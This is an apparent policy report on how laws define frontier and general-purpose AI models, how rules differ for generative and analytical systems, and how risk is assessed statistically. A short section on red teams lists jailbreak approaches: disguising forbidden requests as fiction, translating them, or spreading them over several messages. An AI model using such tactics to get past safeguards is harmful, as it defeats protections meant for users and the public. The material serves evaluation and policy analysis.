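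Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks come from what a company does rather than from the properties of one finished model. For example, a developer may use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or may secure the model's weights poorly. Rules about security, internal use and whistleblowers apply more naturally to an organisation than to a file of parameters. Bank regulation similarly applies stricter supervision to larger banks rather than to particular loans.

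The most serious objection to a test based on company size is that it would miss a dangerous model built by a small company. California's legislature accepted this risk, acknowledging in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Companies could also split into smaller firms to stay below a limit. The three state laws make this harder by counting the revenue of affiliates under common control. A test based only on the company could also impose frontier rules on a large firm that builds only modest models. The states avoid this by combining the company test with a model test.

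The state laws therefore adopt part of the approach. They cover a developer because of its model, and the company's revenue determines how much it has to do. Several of the duties also concern the organisation's conduct, including its internal governance and the security of unreleased weights.

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it is a weaker sign of frontier research than spending. A company can earn billions from other products while doing little AI research, or spend billions on research before it earns anything. The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth, because the laws use figures from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. New York's original spending test was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than the test that replaced it.

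### Who can change the definitions

The EU gave its regulator the most power to change the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers in existing legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block it by objecting, normally within three months. The Commission can change the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way.

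Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and greater hardware efficiency as examples of reasons for changing the 10²⁵ threshold. Better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing lets more companies cross it with models far behind the leading ones, which is a reason to raise it.

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, but the Department of Technology must assess them and recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. All three preferences favour defining models by compute rather than by capability.

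A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will also report each year from 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will do so from 2029. Both can recommend changes to the law. New York's office can also make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to change the 10²⁶ or $500 million thresholds.

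SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but changing the $100 million floor would have required a new law.

If Congress wrote a federal definition, it could let an agency update the definition over time. US export controls on "supercomputers" show why this matters. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

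Federal agencies are often slow to make such changes. They normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This process can take from several months to several years. The White House also reviews economically important rules, which usually adds several months. Agencies can skip some of these steps in urgent cases. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for new limits on sales of AI chips to China.

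Courts may also overturn an agency's definition if Congress did not clearly authorise it. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading and decide for themselves which reading is better. If a federal law described frontier models only in general terms, a developer could challenge an agency's compute threshold on the same grounds. Congress can reduce this risk by stating explicitly that the agency may set and update the threshold.

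Another option is a definition that updates itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests covering models that regulators do not yet understand, by analogy with American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on it counts as new and faces extra controls. Similarly, a model would stop being "frontier" once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. Someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, and, like the one-year rules, this definition would stop covering models that are still dangerous.

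### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The American threshold is ten times higher than the European one, partly because Biden's order set its threshold above any existing model, while the EU set its own low enough to include GPT-4. Both thresholds now cover more models than they did at first, but the EU's covers far more than the American one.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the legal news service MLex, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission's official text of Article 51, which includes amendments to the Act up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

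A higher threshold would let the Commission's staff concentrate on fewer models. If the threshold were 10²⁶, Tern would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it. The burden of proof would move from the developer to the regulator. Frequent changes to the threshold would make it harder for companies to plan training runs that take months to prepare.

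The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would make the 10²⁶ threshold a federal standard. The Center for Data Innovation instead favours a capability-based definition, written by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A lower American threshold is also under discussion. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the rules would cover smaller companies and independent developers, who are less able to absorb the cost. This could give established companies an advantage. Anthropic had earlier supported SB 53, according to an analysis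 by the California State Assembly.

Sacks put the training compute of leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ and about twice the largest known run. Whether the leaders are measured by Sacks's figure or by the largest known run, models well behind them would be above the threshold.

Training costs support his concern about smaller companies. On the assumptions used for Tern, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁷ costs about $1.4 billion. Compliance costs of $1 million per developer would add 7% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1% to the cost of the larger.

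However, this is more an argument against heavy duties for small companies than against the number itself. A federal law could set the threshold at 10²⁵ and still reserve audits and safety frameworks for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Tern's developer would then only have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A federal threshold could also influence the states, because California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

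## How do laws treat generative and analytical systems differently?

The EU's indicative test for general-purpose AI requires a model to meet a compute threshold of 10²³ operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. An analytical model can meet the threshold, but it fails the test if it only returns scores or labels.

### Why generating language counts as evidence

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires breadth and does not mention generation. The European Commission added the output condition in its guidelines. It reasons that a model trained to produce text (including computer code) or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission considers image and video generators narrower, but it includes those that work from written prompts because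 they can produce many kinds of picture for many purposes.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the draft guidelines set the compute threshold at 10²², a tenth of the final figure. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its small example models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The guidelines then apply the test to a series of imaginary models, most of them trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

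| Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcription | Yes, because it writes text | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, because it produces speech | No |
| Songs with lyrics | Yes, because sung words count as speech | No |
| Image upscaling | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
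| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather forecasting | No | No |

The transcription model generates language and has ten times the training compute that the indicative test requires, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it can do competently. Classification therefore depends on how general a model is, and the ability to generate content is only evidence of generality. The Commission can also include a model that fails the indicative test if it is unusually general.

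The upscaling example does not quite fit the test's wording, which refers to images made from text, because an upscaler starts with another image. The classification would be the same either way because the model is too narrow.

The list omits harder cases. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the model described earlier that returns only probabilities for listed options, can answer questions on almost any subject but writes nothing. TabPFN can predict illness in patients and default among borrowers, which might count as two distinct tasks or as one task with different data. Both would need the exception for unusual generality to count as general-purpose, and the guidelines give no example of a model that does. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

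### Bans, high-risk uses and marking in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act applies to what people do with AI systems, not to the models inside them. Even so, most of its rules on uses are either bans and high-risk duties, which mainly cover systems that analyse people, or marking duties, which cover systems that generate content.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as changed by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Article 5 now bans ten practices. Six concern analysing people or collecting the data to do so:

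- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
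- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

Two other bans, on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, could involve either kind of AI. The 2026 amendments added the last two, the only bans aimed specifically at generation. One covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

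Besides systems built for these purposes, the new bans cover general image generators. A provider may not sell one if it has not installed reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make the material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

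The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, marking students' work, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. These are mostly analytical tasks, but the list classifies systems by purpose, not by how they work, so it also covers a chatbot that marks essays. The entry on credit explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

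A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. But one that profiles people is always high-risk. Most credit and hiring models do this, because profiling means automatically evaluating things about a person, such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets transparency duties. A provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty does not apply to ordinary editing help or to changes that leave the meaning of the user's material largely intact. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. It must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed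 the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The article's one duty for analytical systems is to inform people when a system is inferring their emotions or categorising them by biometric data.

In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) expects these duties to improve transparency but argues that they cannot by themselves deal with broader threats such as foreign interference.

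The amended Act phases in its rules over several years:

| Rules | Mainly concern | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | Analysing people | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Generative models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Transparency duties | Generated content | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 |
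| Bans on generating sexual material | Generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Analysing people | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | Either | 2 August 2028 |

iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported in Poland that the two December 2026 changes had just taken effect. The amendments delayed the high-risk rules by at least a year but gave providers of older generative systems only four extra months to start marking their output. As a result, at the end of 2026 the Act regulates generated content more fully than ordinary credit or hiring models, although legislators designed much of the original proposal with those models in mind.

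The delay could have a lasting effect because the high-risk duties will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model that its supplier put on the market in November 2027 without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

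### Separate categories in China and South Korea

China has a separate regulation for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data and keep prohibited content out of the output, which must also uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, further rules have required generated content to carry visible labels and hidden labels in the file's data.

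The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company that used a language model internally to sort job applications would therefore be exempt. It would still have to follow the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which covers automated decisions whatever technology produces them. Under that law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone.

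South Korea put both kinds of rule into one statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines generative AI as a system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce text, sound, images, video or other output. This definition is closer to the statistical sense of "generative" than most legal definitions are. The act also defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Further safety duties depend on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by decree.

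Korea's generative and high-impact categories can overlap. A company must tell users in advance if a product uses either kind of AI. It must also label generated output, while high-impact systems need risk management, human oversight and a way of explaining their results. A language model that assesses loan applications and writes to the applicants would fall into both categories, so its operator would have to meet both sets of requirements.

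### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

The US states of Colorado and California regulate "automated decision-making technology" used to make decisions about people. They define it by its role in a decision, not by whether it is generative.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, regulated "high-risk" systems, as the EU does, but never took effect. According to Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump criticised it as excessive in a December 2025 executive order, and in April 2026 a large AI developer challenged it in court with the support of the US Department of Justice. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit, brought by xAI, delays it.

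According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces predictions, rankings, scores "or other information" that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The phrase "other information" is broad enough to include a paragraph written by a language model. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

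*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026, in Chinese) sets out the duties. A developer must tell its customers what the technology is for, its known limits and the categories of data it was trained on. The organisation using it must notify people before it makes such a decision. If the outcome is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and to tell the person how to ask for a meaningful human review. People can also correct wrong personal data. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 businesses get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

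The main dispute is over what counts as material influence. The law excludes trivial factors, and in August 2026 the attorney general's office invited comments on a lower and a higher standard for deciding what is trivial. A revised draft followed in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the draft's presumption of material influence went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

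California's privacy regulations on automated decisions have the same compliance date, 1 January 2027, but much narrower coverage. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses already covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which leaves out many smaller companies. They also cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations do not apply if a person with the authority to overrule the system understands its output and considers it alongside other information. Colorado's law can still apply when a person makes the final choice, as long as the technology materially influenced that choice.

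### A language model that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool using another company's large language model, and an employer uses it to screen 500 applications for one job. The tool writes a paragraph about each applicant, scores each one out of 100, sends the top 20 to a recruiter, and rejects the other 480.

Under the EU's rules, three companies have different duties. The developer of the language model must meet the duties for general-purpose models, even if nobody uses the model for hiring. If the model also poses systemic risk, the developer must test it for dangerous abilities.

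The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The tool is high-risk even if it only prepares material for the recruiter, because scoring applicants is profiling. From December 2027 the company must assess and manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation and register the tool in an EU database. It must also ensure that the data used to develop and test the tool are suitable and sufficiently representative. That requirement makes sense for a company that trained its own model on past applications, but it is less clear how to apply it to a language model that someone else trained on much of the internet.

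The employer has duties as the user of the system. For example, if a decision significantly harms an applicant, the employer must clearly explain the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. The amendments did not postpone the article that contains this right to an explanation, but they postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so applicants may be unable to rely on the right before December 2027. The employer is already bound by EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

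The tool also generates text, so Article 50 applies. The software company must mark the paragraphs as artificial unless it can show that they hardly change the meaning of the applications. That exception might cover a plain summary, but it would be hard to apply to an assessment of an applicant's suitability. In December 2026, the Act requires a hidden mark on the paragraph about an applicant, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply to the score that determines whether that applicant gets an interview.

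An employer could paste the applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using the hiring tool, but this would not necessarily reduce its duties. Wang and Barocas note that the Act can treat an organisation that changes a system's purpose as the system's provider. The employer might then take on duties that would otherwise belong to the software company.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is simpler to apply to the hiring tool. It counts job applicants who live in the state as consumers and treats ranking and scoring as standard forms of material influence. The law excludes calculators, antivirus software and certain natural-language tools, but a product sold specifically to rank applicants is unlikely to qualify. From January 2027 the employer must therefore notify applicants in advance and offer those it rejects an explanation, corrections and a human review. If an applicant sues under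 the state's anti-discrimination law, the employer and the developer share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended.

The legal outcome depends more on what the tool does than on which model it uses. The table shows the position once all three sets of rules apply, assuming that California's privacy law covers the employer.

| What the tool does | High-risk in the EU? | Covered in Colorado? | Covered in California? |
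|---|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants and rejects most of them automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores applicants, and a recruiter properly reviews every application | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Summarises applications without scores | Only if it profiles applicants or poses a significant risk | Depends on how much the summary influences the decision | Not if a recruiter properly reviews the applications |
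| Writes the rejection letters after a person decides | No | No | No |

The answers in the first two rows would be the same for a boosted-tree model that produced the same scores. The generative model's summaries cause new difficulties. An investigator can check how often the employer followed the scores. But a summary can influence a recruiter by leaving out a promotion or mentioning a career break first, and the recruiter and applicant might not notice. If regulators choose a high standard for material influence, employers could replace visible scores with summaries that have much the same effect and are harder to challenge.

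### The case for regulating uses

Colorado's approach is close to the one that Wang and Barocas recommend with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. They argue that regulators spent a decade developing tools for analytical AI, such as audits and impact assessments, and that several assumptions behind these tools do not hold for generative AI. They identify four differences.

Generative models have no common purpose. Analytical systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all help make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of principles can cover them. A generative model might write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code, and the risks of unsuitable stories, invented legal cases and insecure software have little in common. A regulator that wants one rule for all of them has to base it on technical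 features such as model size or training compute, and the resulting rule covers many uses but addresses none of them in depth.

General models are also harder to evaluate. A developer of an analytical model can compare its predictions with known outcomes for the task it was built for, but tests of a general model's abilities may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular product. Wang and Barocas criticise California's vetoed SB 1047 on these grounds, because the bill would have required developers to judge whether a model could cause critical harm without knowing who would use it or how.

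Generative AI falls under areas of law that rarely applied to analytical AI. A model that writes or draws can reproduce copyrighted work, defame someone or imitate a person's voice for fraud, and it might help someone make a weapon. Copyright lawyers and biosecurity specialists have different expertise and ideas about acceptable risk, so Wang and Barocas doubt that a single AI framework can work for all these fields.

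The remaining difference is in the supply chain. The developer and the user of an analytical system often work together and know what it is for. A generative model may pass from its developer to a company that fine-tunes it, then to another that builds it into a product, and finally to the business that uses it. The developer often cannot foresee harm at the end of the chain, and courts generally hold companies responsible only for harm they could foresee. American product law can distinguish a faulty component from a faulty product, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is hard to tell afterwards whose contribution caused the problem.

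Wang and Barocas conclude that the law should normally target the uses and effects of AI systems. They use the EU's rules on genetically modified crops to illustrate the danger of targeting a technique. The rules covered crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the rules, though they possibly carried equal or greater risks. Compute thresholds carry a similar danger, as Toner and Fist warned.

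They also want regulators to consider every step that leads to a harm. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Controls on suppliers of biological materials could prevent an attack whichever model the attacker used, or even if the attacker used no AI.

Wang and Barocas warn that compute thresholds can catch harmless work such as climate modelling. This part of their argument is less convincing for the EU's 10²³ test, which largely avoids the problem because it also depends on what a model generates and how general it is. Its weather model is excluded for this reason. However, the test cannot separate a language model that writes children's stories from one that screens job applicants, because it was never meant to identify uses.

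### Dangers that exist before any use

A law that regulates only the uses of AI works poorly for abilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. No legitimate business sells a language model as a tool for making nerve agents, so a regulator has no product or approved use to inspect. Making a nerve agent is already a crime, but prosecution may come only after many people have died. If someone steals the model, or its developer publishes the weights, later restrictions on customers will not remove the ability.

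The developer is in the best position to look for such an ability before release. It has the model without safeguards, knows how it trained the model, and can delay the release. A company that builds a hiring tool usually has none of these advantages and no reason to test for knowledge of nerve agents. This is why the EU places additional duties on developers of models with systemic risk.

Outsiders as well as the developer can test a model properly, but for a closed model they need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Under the amended Act reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. It can also request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. A law aimed only at the businesses that use AI would not secure the developer's cooperation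 or give outsiders a right of access.

Wang and Barocas accept much of this objection. They would allow rules based on technical features if rules on uses are clearly impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They suggest that biological weapons might meet these conditions. They also give the example of requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people, which resembles the ban the EU has just introduced. The disagreement is mainly about how often such exceptions are justified.

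Treating catastrophic risk as a problem only for generative AI goes too far. The model for finding toxic compounds that Anderljung and colleagues mention could be purely analytical, scoring molecules that another program proposes. The EU's general-purpose test would exclude it because it is narrow, and Colorado's law would not apply either, since the model might never make a decision about a person. Because both kinds of rule can miss specialised scientific models, the 2023 US executive order had a separate threshold for biological data.

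For most other systems, the two approaches work better together. The company selling the hiring tool is responsible for how the tool treats applicants, but it needs to know the limits of a language model it did not build. The EU requires the model's developer to supply that information, including details of the training data. Without that requirement, the company could test its product but would have trouble finding out why it failed.

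## How does risk assessment differ for generating and analysing?

A bank can find out how often a fraud detector makes mistakes before switching it on. It runs the model on past payments that the developer did not use in training and compares the model's answers with what really happened. This works because the task is fixed, the inputs all have the same form, and each payment was either fraudulent or honest. Wang and Barocas add that another tester with the same data and measures should get the same result.

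Held-out data can still have gaps. For example, a lender's repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. Wang and Barocas also warn that analytical models can fail when the training task differs slightly from the intended one.

### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

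| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. The model classifies 99% of all payments correctly, but that figure means little because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how rare fraud is. In a test on 1,000 frauds and 1,000 honest payments, the same model would have raised 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alerts would have been correct. An assessor therefore needs to know what share of real payments are fraudulent, as well as the model's error rates.

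The bank can also require a higher score before the model raises an alert. If this cut the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the model would produce 700 correct alerts and 999 false ones. About 41% of alerts would be correct, but the bank would miss 300 frauds instead of 100. The better setting depends on how much a missed fraud costs and how much trouble a false alarm causes.

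A very low false-alarm rate can make alerts reliable even when the target is rare. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were correct. The false-alarm rate was 0.0003%, or three per million faces. These figures cover only alerts, so they do not show how many wanted people passed the cameras undetected.

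### Error rates by group

An average can hide large differences between groups of people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that UK police use to search custody photographs for a suspect. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, which the Metropolitan Police had collected for a test in 2022, and a database of about 180,000 images. When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

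The software can also apply a minimum similarity score, below which it returns no match. The laboratory tried different minimums, and some of its searches were for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match would be false.

| Ethnic group | False matches, minimum score 0.8 | Correct matches, minimum score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |
| White | 0.04% | 91% |

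At 0.8, the software falsely matched Black women in 9.9% of searches and Black men in 0.4%, so even the figure for Black people as a whole does not show the large difference between women and men. At 0.9 it made no false matches, but it found the right person less often, and its success rate still differed between groups.

A false match mainly affects the person whose old photograph comes up. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every possible match, and police must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures do not measure how many false matches these checks would catch.

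The people who use a system also choose its settings. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a biased version, complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. The government has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

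### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

The best test of an analytical system measures what happens when people use it. A Swedish trial did this for an AI system that reads mammograms (breast X-rays). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

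In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI estimated each woman's risk, sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with the AI rather than the AI diagnosing alone.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

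| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction.

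Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing and would have appeared much later or never caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to explain the gap.

The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. It did not record ethnicity, so it could not compare error rates between ethnic groups, which the police test did. Even so, few AI systems of any kind have had such a large randomised test against a clear medical outcome.

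### Why open-ended answers are harder to test

A bank's customer-service chatbot has no equivalent set of correct answers. Customers can ask it anything, and thousands of different replies to the same question may be acceptable. Testers have to write their own questions and decide what counts as a bad reply.

The same model's failure rate changes with the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions on prompts that a model should refuse. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the middle one also counts any other answer that is not a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish.

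Chance also matters, because a chatbot can answer a question safely once and harmfully the next time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results for an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported problems on four prompts. It did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users experience.

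The most serious failures may also be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be that high. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the rule puts the maximum risk at about 3/n.

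At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The fraud detector fails far more often, with 100 missed frauds and 9,990 false alarms per million payments, but the bank knows roughly what each mistake costs. The chatbot's failures are rarer, but they could range from a rude reply to help with a weapon.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write variations of one prompt, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others too. With ten variations of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's rough correction treats 10,000 tests as equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3 to almost 6 in 10,000.

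The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real questions. The benchmarks can still be useful, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a tester who finds no failures on one set of prompts cannot put a limit on the failure rate for a different set without reason to think the two are alike.

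Benchmarks are still useful for common failures. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 458 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate increase tenfold. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate equally well, the assessor would need about 46,000 prompts with no harmful answers. Kaur concludes that today's benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

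Researchers have looked for ways around this limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then uses the riskiest questions to forecast how the model will behave when many more people use it. This can warn of failures that have not yet occurred, but it relies on past questions being a good guide to future ones. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments also collect reports of harm after release, because no amount of testing beforehand will prevent every failure.

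### Searching for failures with red teams

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures, so developers also use red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. A red team might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, translate it into another language, or spread it over several messages. If one approach fails, the team learns from the response and tries another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers found weaknesses in every system's safeguards. But for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. The effort an attack takes is therefore more informative than whether it succeeds.

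A red team that finds and can reproduce a failure proves the failure is possible, but finding nothing proves much less, and how much depends on the team's skill. Kaur gives a hypothetical team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails against a new model, that result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

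A team can measure its success rate by practising on a model known to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the results. A team that tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has completed only one independent trial. Counting the prompts as a hundred trials would make a clean result look much stronger than it is.

### Can a model help a novice do harm?

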